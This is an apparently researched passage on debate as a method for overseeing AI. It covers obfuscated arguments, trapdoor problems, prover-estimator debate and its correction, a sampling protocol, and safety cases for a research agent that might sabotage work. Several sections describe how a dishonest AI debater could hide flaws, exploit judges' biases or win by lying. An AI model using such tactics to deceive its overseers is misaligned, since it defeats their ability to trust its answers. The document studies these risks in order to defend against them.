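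When the opponent can only guess, a second debater helps no more than random spot checks. Chen and colleagues show that, with a single AI system, a checker needs to ask on the order of a hundred questions, however long the argument is, if changing up to 1% of the human answers could never alter the result. They think many tasks could be made to tolerate such errors, for instance by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. The dishonest argument about factors can't tolerate them, because one false claim among the thousand is enough to make its conclusion false.

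Factoring may be an unusual case. One reader of the 2024 post suspected that obfuscated arguments are possible only in special circumstances, because the debater has to spread the chance of error thinly over many steps. Someone who gives a false translation from an unfamiliar language, for example, might soon contradict themselves. The reader thought researchers might learn to recognise these circumstances. The reply was that weaker versions are common. Whenever the task is to find the best of something, a debater can offer the best answer found so far while knowing that more work would find a better one. In those cases, the judge can give the opponent more computing time and see whether the answer changes. This doesn't work for factoring, because the search gives no partial answers before it finds a factor. Nobody in the exchange had a proof of how often real questions are like factoring.

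### What debaters with limited computing power can establish

Barnes and Christiano had already argued in 2020 that, in general, a judge can trust essentially only the conclusions that an honest debater with limited computing power has the resources to verify. In complexity theory terms, debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only answers in the class MA. A yes-or-no question belongs to MA if an efficient checker, who may toss coins, can test polynomial-length proofs that the answer is yes. The checker must accept some proof more than two-thirds of the time when the answer is yes, and must accept every supposed proof less than one-third of the time when the answer is no. MA contains all of NP but, as far as anyone knows, is much smaller than PSPACE, the class that perfect debaters could reach.

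Barnes and Christiano offered this as an analogy, without proof. The 2023 theorems fit it closely, since doubly-efficient debate covers the problems in MA that meet the condition on K. On this account, debate reduces the judge's work, perhaps from a million human checks to a fixed number, but it does not let the judge trust arguments too long for the debaters themselves to go through. Debate is still useful for a contract that an AI system can check but a lawyer has no time to read. It is of little use for an expert's hunch, or a model's learned shortcut, whose full justification nobody can write down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether there is an intermediate model of debate, in which the honest debater always has a feasible strategy and nobody has to write out the full argument.

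Even if debaters have enough computing power to carry out a strategy, it is useful only if training finds it. The theorems assume that the debaters already know how the judge decides. Lechner and colleagues drop this assumption and treat debaters as learners who see only the verdicts. One of their examples has a single yes-or-no question and two possible arguments. The first argument makes the judge give the correct answer whatever the reply, and the second makes the judge adopt whatever answer the responder gives. A proposer who picks an answer and an argument at random has a one-in-four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the second argument. If the responder then agrees instead of objecting, the proposer wins and has no reason ever to change.

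A responder might well agree, because a standard training goal, keeping worst-case losses low, gives it no reason to object. In the worst case, the proposer always has an unbeatable argument, so the responder loses every round whatever it does. Over many rounds, such a pair gives the wrong answer at least a quarter of the time on average. If rounds that no responder could have won don't count toward the responder's score, it learns to object, and the expected number of wrong answers falls to at most 1.5 in total. In another example, opponents trained with this better score can still be wrong half the time, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake.

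Errors by the judge can multiply the mistakes debaters make while learning. Lechner and colleagues construct problems that cooperating debaters can learn with at most d mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge is wrong in k rounds, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to d times k. By comparison, a learner who sees the true answers, apart from k false ones, can usually keep its mistakes close to k. These examples are artificial and do not show how often training would go wrong in practice. But they do show that proving what honest debaters can do with limited resources does not establish what trained debaters will do.

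### Setting a problem with a secretly known answer

The 2024 post also proposes a way to make recursion work. In the factoring example, the dishonest debater makes a false claim about one or two ranges and pretends to know the answer for all 1,000. The opponent may be able to expose this pretence without finding a factor of the original number.

To do so, the opponent multiplies two large primes and gives the product to a fresh copy of the first debater that has not seen the debate. The copy has to say whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If it wrongly says no, as confidently as before, the opponent can name the factor because it picked the primes. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* calls this a trapdoor problem. Under the proposed rules, an opponent who catches the copy in a wrong answer may continue the debate on the trapdoor problem, whose answer it knows. If the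 copy answers correctly, the opponent must dispute a step of the original argument, as in ordinary recursive debate.

The proposal works only if the opponent can create a problem together with its answer, even though the opponent could not solve such problems from scratch. The first debater must also be unable to tell these trapdoor problems from the ones that come up in the debate. If the opponent's primes were noticeably smaller than those in the debate's other problems, for instance, a dishonest debater could admit ignorance about the trapdoor problems and keep bluffing about the others.

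Some problems do not meet the first requirement. A cryptographic hash function, h, turns any input into a string of fixed length. Computing h is easy, but finding an input that gives a chosen output is practically impossible. Suppose the problem is to find, for a given string x, a string w such that h(x, w) is all zeros. The opponent cannot prepare an example with a known answer, because finding even one suitable pair of x and w requires the same hard search.

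A small change removes the obstacle. Suppose the problem gives both x and a target y, and asks for a w such that h(x, w) = y. The opponent can then pick x and w at random, compute y, and keep w secret. Nobody who sees only x and y can tell that the opponent prepared them this way. The trick seems to depend on whether the person setting the problem may choose the target. Many well-known puzzles allow this, but the post gives no general rule for telling which questions do.

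One possible rule would require every problem to turn up about as often as its opposite. The opponent could then take any candidate solution and set whichever version of the problem it solves. For example, given a map and a route, the opponent would ask for a route of at most ten stops if this one is short enough, and for a route of more than ten stops if it is not. Finding a short route is easy, but finding a long one that never visits the same place twice is, in general, as hard as any problem in NP. The rule would therefore require honest debaters to solve problems for which no efficient method is known.

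Another reader objected that the copy could just answer "I don't know". The judge cannot treat that answer as proof of dishonesty, because a debater may know the factors of the original number for a special reason, such as having created it, and still be unable to factor the new one. The reply was that the proposal does need an argument that the two problems are about equally hard. Repeatedly answering "I don't know" to similar problems would then be evidence that the debater doesn't know the answer to the original one either. Nobody had found a useful way to define that similarity precisely, and the researchers were already preparing a different protocol that doesn't rely on it.

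## A proposed repair: putting probabilities on the steps

The protocol in preparation was prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in June 2025 and corrected in July 2026. A debater who doubts an argument says how likely each subclaim is to be true, without having to locate the flaw. The debater who made the argument then has to find a mistake in those probabilities, and gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw neither side can find.

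### How the debate proceeds

The two debaters have different jobs. The prover answers the question and defends the answer, while the estimator only gives probabilities. A debate on a yes-or-no question goes as follows:

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes. The prover gets a small opening reward, which on average is proportional to the probability the estimator gave to the prover's answer.
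2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim, and may make one depend on whether others are true.
4. The protocol works out what these probabilities imply for the claim and compares the result with the estimator's earlier figure. The prover wins the difference if it named the right direction and loses it if it named the wrong one. If it said "about right", it gets nothing.
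5. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it believes is wrong, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim.
6. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim, and the protocol compares the estimator's probability with the human's answer.

Suppose the estimator gives a claim a 30% chance of being true, then gives the subclaims probabilities that together imply 80%. A prover who had said 30% was too low wins, on average, 0.5 times the stakes of that round. The estimator loses the same amount, and each round has much higher stakes than the one before.

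*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares an obfuscated argument to a programmer's submission that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure it contains bugs without being able to point to one, and the programmer may not know where they are either. As the estimator, the reviewer can give low probabilities to the claims that the code works, and the programmer then has to show that one of those probabilities is too low.

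### Ten subclaims, one of them false

Suppose both debaters know that a claim is false. A dishonest prover supports it with ten subclaims that must all be true for the argument to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. The estimator assigns the main claim a probability of zero and each subclaim a probability of 90%, with the condition that exactly one of the ten is false. Without that condition, the estimates would be inconsistent, since ten independent claims at 90% each would all be true about 35% of the time.

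The prover must now pick a subclaim and say whether the estimator's probability is too low or too high. It will probably pick a true subclaim, for which the estimate of 90% is too low by 0.1. If it says "too low", it wins 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, for an average of zero. Saying "too high" reverses the wins and losses, so it also averages zero.

If the prover splits the chosen subclaim into ten in the same way, there is a 10% chance that one of the new subclaims is false, so the estimator gives each a 99% chance of being true. If the prover picks a true one, as is likely, the estimator is off by only 1/100. Higher stakes in later rounds could still make such small errors valuable, but the prover cannot profit from them on average, because it would win 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and lose 0.99 in the other.

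One commenter on the post asked what happens if the prover knows which subclaim is false and the estimator does not. The prover could then pick that subclaim, call the estimator's 90% too high and win 0.9. Irving replied that the theory assumes two debaters with the same abilities, such as two copies of one model, and that the estimator may also need access to the prover's reasoning. If the prover is a stronger or very different model, it can hide flaws from the estimator, and the guarantee fails.

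### Why a dishonest prover cannot profit

Few real arguments have exactly one false step that is equally likely to be at any point, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result. For any prover strategy, there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth. Because the prover cannot reliably say whether the estimator's probabilities are too high or too low, it earns almost nothing after the opening reward.

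The proof builds this estimator by repeated correction, starting with the same probability for every combination of answers. If some test based on the prover's abilities can distinguish these probabilities from the correct answers, the proof adjusts the probabilities to make that test fail, and the process repeats. A standard result about this kind of correction limits how many corrections are needed, and therefore how much computation the estimator needs.

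Nobody can carry out this construction, because each correction requires knowing the correct answers. The proof shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but training would still have to find it another way. However, the proof does not depend on how the subclaims support the main claim, so the protocol is sound even for long, unstable arguments.

### Why an honest prover needs a stable argument

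Now suppose the claim is true and a dishonest estimator gives it a 20% chance. The honest prover says this is too low and splits the claim into true subclaims. If the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims imply much more than 20%, it has contradicted itself and the prover wins the difference. If they still imply about 20%, the estimator must be underrating at least one subclaim, and the prover continues the debate on the one it underrates most. The estimator faces the same choice in every round until a human judges the last claim. Because the stakes rise steeply from round to round, a win in a late round outweighs everything the prover may have lost earlier.

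This fails if the estimator can hide a large error by spreading it across many subclaims. Suppose the main claim depends on 100 subclaims, all true and all necessary. The estimator predicts that exactly one is false, with a 1% chance for each. This implies that the main claim is certainly false, when it is actually true. Yet each subclaim gets a probability of 99%, which is off by only one percentage point, so the prover has only small errors to point to.

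An honest estimator would give the same probabilities for an obfuscated argument with 100 steps, and those probabilities would be correct. The protocol avoids rewarding the obfuscated argument by removing the incentive to make any argument of this kind, true or false. It remains sound, since a dishonest prover cannot win this way, but it is no longer complete, since an honest prover may not be able to win either.

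### Measuring stability

An argument is stable if its conclusion is unlikely to change when each subclaim has only a small chance of being wrong. To make this exact, let f be the rule that turns answers to the subclaims into an answer to the main claim, and let z\* be the list of correct answers. Consider any way of assigning probabilities to possible lists of answers, z, such that each individual answer has at most a chance ε of being wrong. The argument is stable with parameter ρ if, for every such assignment,

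Pr[f(z) ≠ f(z\*)] ≤ ρε.

When ρ is small, small doubts about the subclaims can add up to only a modest doubt about the conclusion. Li and colleagues point out that ρ is equivalent to fractional block sensitivity, a measure complexity theorists were already using.

They illustrate it with a claim that counts as true if most published studies support it, and two-thirds do. Suppose there are 90 studies and 60 support the claim. The claim loses its majority only if at least 15 of the 60 are wrong. If each is wrong with probability at most ε, the expected number of wrong ones is at most 60ε. The chance that 15 or more are wrong is therefore at most 60ε/15, or 4ε, so ρ is 4.

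An estimator can reach this limit by assigning a 40% chance that a quarter of the supporting studies, chosen at random, are all wrong together. Each study then has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the conclusion has a 40% chance. If the claim needed all 60 studies to be right, ρ would be 60, and the estimator could make the conclusion look certainly false while giving each study less than a 2% chance of being wrong.

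Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider stability a natural requirement for questions that depend on human judgment. Researchers who combine many studies often drop each one in turn to see whether the result changes, and distrust a result that depends on a single study.

### The error in the first version

The 2025 version of the paper defined stability incorrectly. Under its definition, an argument is stable if the conclusion changes by less than ρε, with ρ below 1, when each subclaim's probability moves by less than ε, whatever the answers to the subclaims before it. In the example of the 90 studies, this means that each supporting study has less than a 10% chance of being wrong, even if the previous ones were all wrong. The chance that 15 or more of the 60 are wrong is then below 0.1%, so the argument looks extremely stable.

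That definition leaves out the possibility that many studies are wrong together. Including it raises the chance from below 0.1% to 40%. The corrected version of July 2026 uses a parameter that includes joint errors. On this measure, ρ is at least 1 for any argument whose conclusion depends on its subclaims, because there may be a chance ε that all the subclaims that matter are wrong at once. The 2025 theorem required a ρ of 1/2.

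The correction also affects a method from the 2025 paper for making arguments stable. If every human judgment in an argument has enough independent evidence behind it, the debaters can replace each judgment with a majority vote over that evidence. John von Neumann used a similar idea in 1956 to design reliable circuits from unreliable parts. Voting works well against scattered errors, but it doesn't help against errors that occur together in one step if the conclusion still needs every step. Suppose an argument has 100 necessary steps, each resting on many sources that agree. An estimator can claim that half the sources for one randomly chosen step are wrong together. The conclusion then fails 200 times as often as any single source, so ρ is 200, compared with 100 before the votes.

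Even under the 2025 definition, the method required someone to know that the evidence was independent, which the protocol cannot check. Ten newspaper reports that copy one agency story are one source, and a vote among them will repeat that story's mistakes with high confidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that stability itself matters only for completeness, but anyone who uses voting to achieve it needs independence for safety as well.

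### What the theorem promises

For questions of length n, the 2025 version gives two bounds on the prover's average reward:

- Completeness: an honest prover can earn at least (1 − ε)/n, however powerful the estimator is, if the argument is stable and the prover can answer every subclaim correctly.
- Soundness: whatever strategy the prover uses, some estimator can hold its average reward to at most p/n + η. Here p is the proportion of questions that the prover answers correctly, and η is a margin that the estimator can reduce by doing more computation.

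If we ignore η, a prover that is right 80% of the time can earn at most 0.8/n against the best estimator, while one that is always right can earn nearly 1/n. Training for reward should therefore push the prover towards correct answers. If almost all the questions have stable arguments, the theorem implies that a prover that can no longer improve its reward answers more than a fraction 1 − 4ε of the questions correctly. With ε at 10%, this guarantees only 60%. Guaranteeing 96% requires an ε of 1%, and under the 2025 scoring rule each round must then have 800 times the stakes of the one before.

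The soundness bound is an average over many questions, so it does not guarantee that the judge reaches the right verdict in any particular debate. The estimator's best strategy also depends on the prover's, so training has to let the estimator keep adapting. Li and colleagues removed both limitations in October 2026 with a different protocol.

### Why the number of subclaims must stay small

To make its probabilities indistinguishable from the truth, the estimator has to keep track of every combination of answers to the subclaims. With q subclaims there are 2^q combinations, so 10 subclaims have 1,024. In the corrected version, the computation the estimator needs grows with 2^(3q), compared with 2^(2q) in the 2025 version. The corrected factor is about a billion for 10 subclaims and a billion billion for 20.

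The prover therefore has to split each claim into a few subclaims and rely on repeated rounds to reach the details. This conflicts with gaining stability from a large body of evidence. For the vote over 90 studies, the factor 2^(3q) is about 10^81. For a vote among six studies, four of them in favour, ρ is also 4, but the factor is only about 262,000. So stable arguments with few subclaims exist, but a prover cannot simply put the whole literature into one round.

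The saving is also smaller than it first appears. An honest prover's reward differs from a dishonest one's by less than 1/n, so η must be less than 1/n too. In the 2025 bound, the estimator's computation grows with n and with 1/η², which multiply to at least n³. Writing out the whole argument, as doubly-efficient debate requires, would take less computation unless the argument had more than about n³ steps. For an argument of n⁴ steps with ε at 10%, the formula for q gives more than 100 million subclaims per round, before multiplying by a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. A trained estimator might do well with far less computation than the proof needs for its guarantee, but the theorem gives no reason to expect a practical saving on questions of ordinary length.

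### What the result changes

Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments in 2020, praised the technical work in a comment on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving. But Barnes did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether such arguments are a problem for recursive methods, and called the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, "a bit misleading". Irving agreed with the comment. Barnes expected the next version to have a new title, but the July 2026 version kept the old one. Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledge in the post that the paper does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments.

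Jacob Pfau, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, asked Barnes to explain. Pfau thought that most people who knew of the problem should change their views significantly on learning that it affects only completeness. Pfau suggested that Barnes might instead doubt that the estimator's strategy was efficient enough to matter in practice. Barnes replied that the problem had always been one of completeness, since a judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. In Barnes's view, the new protocol does not solve the examples in the 2020 post.

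The physics debates support Barnes on this point. The honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano drew were unstable, so an honest physicist who used them in a prover-estimator debate would not be guaranteed to win. Pfau's point still matters for safety, because a method that sometimes fails to support a correct answer is less dangerous than one that rewards a false answer. Before 2025, no one had proved that any recursive protocol avoids rewarding false answers when the debaters have limited computing power.

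Barnes thought the problem might still be manageable because obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice. They may be hard to construct for most claims, or honest debaters may usually be able to find an argument that is both short and stable. Barnes thought the physics debaters might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. Length also matters, since an argument in which every step is necessary may still work if it has only five steps.

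Alternatively, a protocol might detect whether the debaters would know where to look if an argument contained a flaw. Mathematicians can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, but they have no such intuition about a claim that a range of numbers contains no factor of RSA-2048. Prover-estimator debate does not distinguish these cases, but a protocol that did could accept some long, fragile arguments and reject others.

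How often honest debaters can find stable arguments is an empirical question. Pfau proposed testing it with debates about whether a textbook uses one particular theorem to prove another, where the debaters can see the textbook's proof and the judge cannot. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct. The honest debater would then have to argue from a sense of which proof is natural, and Pfau did not know what independent evidence for that would look like. Irving said that experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes wanted future experiments to use well-trained judges and to test whether debate gives the right answer very reliably, rather than whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

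Charlie Steiner, another commenter, pointed out that the prover could exploit judges' biases, a separate problem from hidden flaws. Suppose human judges tend to believe cheerful claims and doubt gloomy ones. The prover writes the subclaims and chooses which to pursue, so it can phrase them to take advantage of this bias. The estimator could predict and report the biased verdicts, but these need not be consistent with one another, and the prover wins whenever the estimator's figures are inconsistent. Irving replied that systematic bias can give wrong answers even if people judge every branch of the argument, so the problem may exist before the protocol is applied. Some protocols may resist certain biases, but this one does not remove the advantage of a position that judges are inclined to believe.

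### From the theorem to trained models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models with the protocol. They used questions about long reading passages from the QuALITY benchmark, and larger language models checked the final subclaims in place of a human. Both debaters started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about one billion parameters. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to match the checkers' verdicts, and the prover to find claims that the estimator misjudged and to support correct answers. Training did not produce reliably truthful arguments. The debaters either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into strategies that conveyed no information.

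Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn, and argue that the models' small size is not the only cause. The result is consistent with the proof, which shows that a good estimator exists but not how to find it. But the experiment is weak evidence about stronger models. Even before training, the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability. The rewards also differed from those in the theorem, and nobody had established that the questions had stable arguments.

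Some plans for showing that AI systems are safe already depend on a protocol of this kind. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The argument has four main claims: the agent has learned to play the debate game well, the game rewards correct answers, the agent stays about as honest once in use, and the company can tolerate the remaining errors.

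The second claim needs a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, and Buhl and colleagues had prover-estimator debate in mind. They left the space for evidence of stability blank because they did not yet know how to fill it. They argue that this gap limits the system's usefulness more than its safety, since the protocol returns no answer when a question has no stable argument. The theorem supports their argument only in part. Developers can tell from the prover's average reward whether training has succeeded overall, but not which individual answers to distrust.

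Buhl and colleagues also note that prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination, so a prover could shift the meaning of a term without being caught. They expect good human judgment to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure. Partly for this reason, they restrict the agent to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, on which they expect people to be less systematically biased, and exclude questions that involve value judgments.

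## A simpler repair and the limit on what it can check

Prover-estimator debate guarantees correct answers only on average, and its estimator has to keep adapting to the prover. Li and colleagues, including four of the six people who wrote the corrected version, have published a protocol without either drawback. It doesn't use probabilities. The opponent looks at how an argument fits together, then either rejects it as too fragile or picks one subclaim at random to examine. They also prove that no protocol can check such arguments with far fewer questions if the only way to learn a human judgment is to ask for it.

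### Rejecting an argument or sampling from it

Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining answers, such as "the claim is true if most published papers support it", and on a limit, ρ, to how fragile an argument may be. The debate then goes as follows:

1. The first debater answers the question, splits the claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. If these answers do not lead to the debater's main answer under the agreed rule, the debater loses.
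2. The opponent calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims. If the result is above ρ, the first debater loses at once.
3. Otherwise, the opponent draws one subclaim at random, favouring those on which the conclusion depends most. The first debater has to defend the answer to that subclaim, and the debate returns to step 1.
4. After d rounds, a human judges the one subclaim that remains. The first debater wins if the human gives the same answer.

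Suppose an AI agent has to defend a statistical assumption in a social science paper it wrote. It says that 66 of the 99 published papers on the subject are sound and support the assumption. If fewer than half of the 99 actually do, the agent must have misdescribed at least 17 of the 66. A paper drawn at random from the 66 then has at least about a 26% chance of being misdescribed, so the opponent doesn't need to know which ones are. Now suppose the agent says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. If it misdescribed even one of them, most papers don't support the assumption, and a random draw might have only a 2% chance of finding the error. The opponent can win by pointing this out.

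Here the opponent needs to know only how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, whereas in the 2018 game the opponent had to know which subclaim was false. A dishonest debater therefore gains nothing from a flaw that neither side can locate.

### Measuring how well errors can hide

The measure in step 2 is fractional block sensitivity, the quantity that also defines stability in prover-estimator debate. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims whose answers, if all of them changed, would change the conclusion. Any 17 of the 66 supporting papers form such a block. To find the sensitivity, give each block B a weight w_B and

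maximise Σ w_B, where every w_B ≥ 0 and, for each subclaim, the weights of the blocks that contain it add up to at most 1.

A dishonest debater can best hide errors by choosing at random which block to lie about, with probabilities equal to the weights divided by their total, ρ. Each subclaim then has at most a 1/ρ chance of being false, so a higher sensitivity lets the debater make each subclaim less likely to be false. When 66 of the 99 papers support the conclusion, the best plan is to lie about 17 of those 66, chosen at random. Each is then false with probability 17/66, and the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9. When only 50 papers support it, each of them is a block by itself and can have a weight of 1, so the sensitivity is 50. If a conclusion needs all 99 subclaims to be true, the sensitivity is 99.

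This is a linear program, a problem of maximising or minimising a weighted sum under limits that are also weighted sums. Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, and here the two have the same best value. The dual gives each subclaim i a weight t_i and asks the opponent to

minimise Σ t_i, where every t_i ≥ 0 and, in each sensitive block, the weights add up to at least 1.

To search for the lies, the opponent divides these weights by their total, ρ, and draws a subclaim with the resulting probabilities. Every block has a weight of at least 1, so the draw has at least a 1/ρ chance of landing in whichever block contains the lies. Each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, and the other 33 get none.

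With q subclaims there can be almost 2^q blocks, which is too many to list when q is 99. For a majority vote, though, the opponent can work out the weights from the margin alone.

### Why a false claim eventually loses

Suppose the first debater's main answer is false, and let B be the set of subclaims that the debater has answered wrongly. B cannot be empty, because the agreed rule turns correct answers to the subclaims into a correct answer to the claim. Correcting every answer in B would change the conclusion, so B is a sensitive block, and the opponent has at least a 1/ρ chance of drawing a subclaim from it. If that happens, the debater has to defend another false answer, and the same reasoning applies in the next round. The chance that the debater is still defending a falsehood after d rounds, when the human judges it, is therefore at least

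(1/ρ)^d = ρ^−d.

A debater who tries to escape by giving inconsistent answers or an overly sensitive argument loses sooner. An honest debater with a sufficiently robust argument passes every check and always wins.

With ρ = 4, three rounds and 99 subclaims per round, a single run exposes a false claim with a probability of at least 1 in 64. About 190 runs raise this to 95%. Those runs require 190 human judgments, while the full argument has 99³ = 970,299 endpoints. The first debater writes 297 subclaims per run, or at most 56,430 in all. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgment, but the debater would have to write out the whole argument.

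The saving depends on the margin. The same formula gives these figures for other arguments with 99 subclaims in each of three rounds:

| Argument in every round | Sensitivity | Guaranteed chance of exposing a false claim in one run | Runs for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, all 99 in favour | 2.0 | 1 in 8 | 22 |
| Majority vote, 66 in favour | 3.9 (limit set at 4) | 1 in 64 | about 190 |
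| Majority vote, 55 in favour | 9.2 | 1 in 770 | about 2,300 |
| Majority vote, 50 in favour | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 374,000 |
| All 99 must be true | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | about 2.9 million |

In the last two cases, checking every supporting endpoint once would be quicker. Greater depth also requires more runs. With ρ = 4 and ten rounds, 95% confidence takes about 3.1 million runs.

These figures assume that the human judge is always right, since in the model the correct answer to the last subclaim is whatever the human says. If people instead wrongly rejected 1% of true subclaims, an honest debater would lose at least one of 190 runs about 85% of the time, so a single loss would not prove that a debater had lied. Using the majority answer of three people each time would reduce the 85% to about 6%, if their mistakes were independent.

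### What improves on the earlier protocol

The new guarantee holds for each question separately, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary. Developers can therefore repeat the debate on an important question until they are confident of the verdict, instead of inferring from average rewards that most answers are probably right.

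Li and colleagues also describe honest play as a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning that its guarantee holds whatever the other side does. An opponent who happened to know which subclaim was false could do even better by choosing it directly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommended updating the estimator in prover-estimator debate several times for each prover update. The new opponent follows a fixed calculation and, at least in the model, needs no training.

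The new protocol also allows arguments with many more subclaims, because an honest first debater's work grows only in proportion to the number of subclaims, q. The earlier theorem had a factor of 2^(3q), which is about 10^89 for 99 subclaims.

But both protocols cover the same class of problems, and the first debater still must know the answer to every subclaim. People also have to choose the combining rule well. If journals mostly publish positive results, a large majority of sound papers may support a false claim, and the protocol will confirm it. Li and colleagues require a rule that people can easily verify is valid, but a dishonest debater would benefit from any rule that only seems valid. The paper reports no experiments, so nobody knows yet how the protocol works with language models and real judges.

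### Why no protocol can do much better

To prove the limit, Li and colleagues give the checking side every advantage. The judge and an honest opponent work together, see the whole argument at once, and may discuss it with the first debater. They can learn what a person would say about an endpoint only by asking the human-judgment oracle. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every split, then being right with probability 1 − ε takes at least

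(1 − 2ε)ρ^d

questions. For ρ = 4, three rounds and 95% reliability, this is 58 questions, compared with about 190 for the protocol.

The proof uses the plan for hiding errors. Because sensitivities multiply from one level to the next, every true claim has a set of endpoints whose answers would reverse the conclusion if they changed, and a checker who asks m questions has at most an m/ρ^d chance of asking about any of them. If the checker asks about none of them, the checker sees exactly the same thing whether the claim is true or false. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano suggested that people may be able to trust only arguments whose flaws a random search would find. The lower bound shows that they were nearly right within this model, since a random search with the best weights is about as good as any method.

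The bound counts the opponent's predictions of human judgments as well as the judge's questions. It is therefore consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge asks about one step but the opponent has gone through every step. It is also consistent with *Debate is efficient with your time*, where the judge reads very little because the opponent can name the faulty step.

The theorem also requires every endpoint to pose a different question. An argument that relies on the same few judgments repeatedly can take much less work to check. More importantly, the model treats human judgment as a black box, so the answer to one question reveals nothing about the others. Real judgments are related, and a protocol that used, for instance, a mathematician's sense of which lemma is wrong could do better than the bound. Li and colleagues also suggest that the opponent might exploit the first debater's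 limited computing power, which is the idea behind trapdoor problems.

Chen and colleagues show how much it helps to know that an oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial, a formula so constrained that two different ones agree at only a few points. A lie about one answer then changes the formula's value almost everywhere, so a checker can detect it with a single question at a random point. Anyone can extend a database of yes-or-no entries into such a formula. But if the oracle is a person's judgment, the random point would almost never correspond to a question that anyone could ask.

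Irving pointed out in the discussion of his post with Brown-Cohen that similar algebra can give any argument plenty of independent evidence. This does not help either, because the debaters may be unable to settle the new subclaims. A usable argument has to be robust, short enough, and made of claims that the debater can settle.

### True claims that now lose

Under the new rules, a debater with a true claim loses if every available argument for it is too sensitive, even if every step is correct, because the judge never examines any of the steps. Raising ρ allows more of these arguments, but the number of runs grows with ρ^d, and the lower bound shows that this growth is largely unavoidable.

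Some answers are at a disadvantage because of their form. An argument that names one damaged box in a warehouse has a sensitivity of 1, while an argument that none of the 1,000 boxes is damaged has a sensitivity of 1,000. A false report of damage cannot win under the protocol, because the judge can look at the box. But when all the boxes are intact, nobody can show that under a sensitivity limit of 4.

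The rules can even reward lying about such questions. If the only argument for the true answer is fragile, a debater who presents it loses every run. A debater who defends the false answer by pretending that 66 papers support it passes the sensitivity check and may win as many as 63 runs out of 64. Even if the debater has to survive all 190 runs, lying may succeed about 5% of the time. Li and colleagues' guarantee that honesty is the best strategy therefore applies only to questions whose true answers have robust arguments. For other questions, developers would have to let the debater decline to answer, and make declining worth more than the small chance of a successful lie. They should also treat a loss for excessive sensitivity as no verdict, since it is not evidence for the opposite answer.

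### Whether fragile arguments deserve to lose

Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural, arguing that people should be very suspicious of an argument that depends on fuzzy human judgment at every step and fails if one judgment is wrong. Chen and colleagues independently argue that because people make mistakes, a result that a few mistaken answers could reverse does not mean much. Arithmetic supports both groups. If 99 independent judgments are each right 99% of the time, all of them are right only 37% of the time. A majority of 66 to 33 would almost certainly survive the same error rate.

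The defence is weaker when the steps are more reliable. If each step is 99.99% reliable, a chain of 99 steps holds 99% of the time. Many mathematical proofs are closer to this case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having debaters write proofs of mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, and keeping debate for less precise claims.

The answer to some questions can depend on a single detail, however good the evidence is. In a legal contract, one bad passage among 1,000 changes the right verdict, so the contract does not meet Chen and colleagues' condition for spot checks. Asking several people about each passage makes the individual judgments more reliable, but the verdict still depends on every passage. Any claim that a plan has no fatal weakness also depends on every part of the plan, and this is often the claim people most need to check before acting.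 Sometimes a debater can find another argument that does not depend on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a programmer could offer many overlapping tests, so that the case for the code does not depend on any one of them. A debater needs only one such argument, and training would reward finding it.

Barnes and Christiano's 2020 objection concerns experts who have good reason to be confident but no robust argument that a layperson could check. Li and colleagues say that a judge who sees only a long chain of steps is right to doubt it. The expert's answer may still be correct. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes mentioned Christiano's example of unsupervised translation, where a model learns to translate without any paired texts. The model may translate a sentence correctly but have no compact, robust argument that the translation is right.

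Barnes thought such cases might be relatively rare, while the 2020 post says that many important decisions lack arguments that are small or robust enough. Neither claim is based on a count, and Chen and colleagues list which realistic tasks are robust as an open question. The lower bound makes the answer more important, because better rules alone will not help with fragile arguments if human judgment remains a black box. For decisions that lack suitable arguments, Barnes and Christiano thought researchers could either look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find the flaws, or find grounds for trusting what a model has learned from its training data without verifying each conclusion through debate.

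## Formal models of questions that favour one answer

An honest debater can know every relevant fact and still lose because the true answer takes longer to support. This can happen even when the argument has no hidden flaw, as with the claim that a warehouse contains no damaged box. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) modelled such debates mathematically. Economists had already studied the similar problem of how much a decision maker can learn from interested parties who choose what to reveal.

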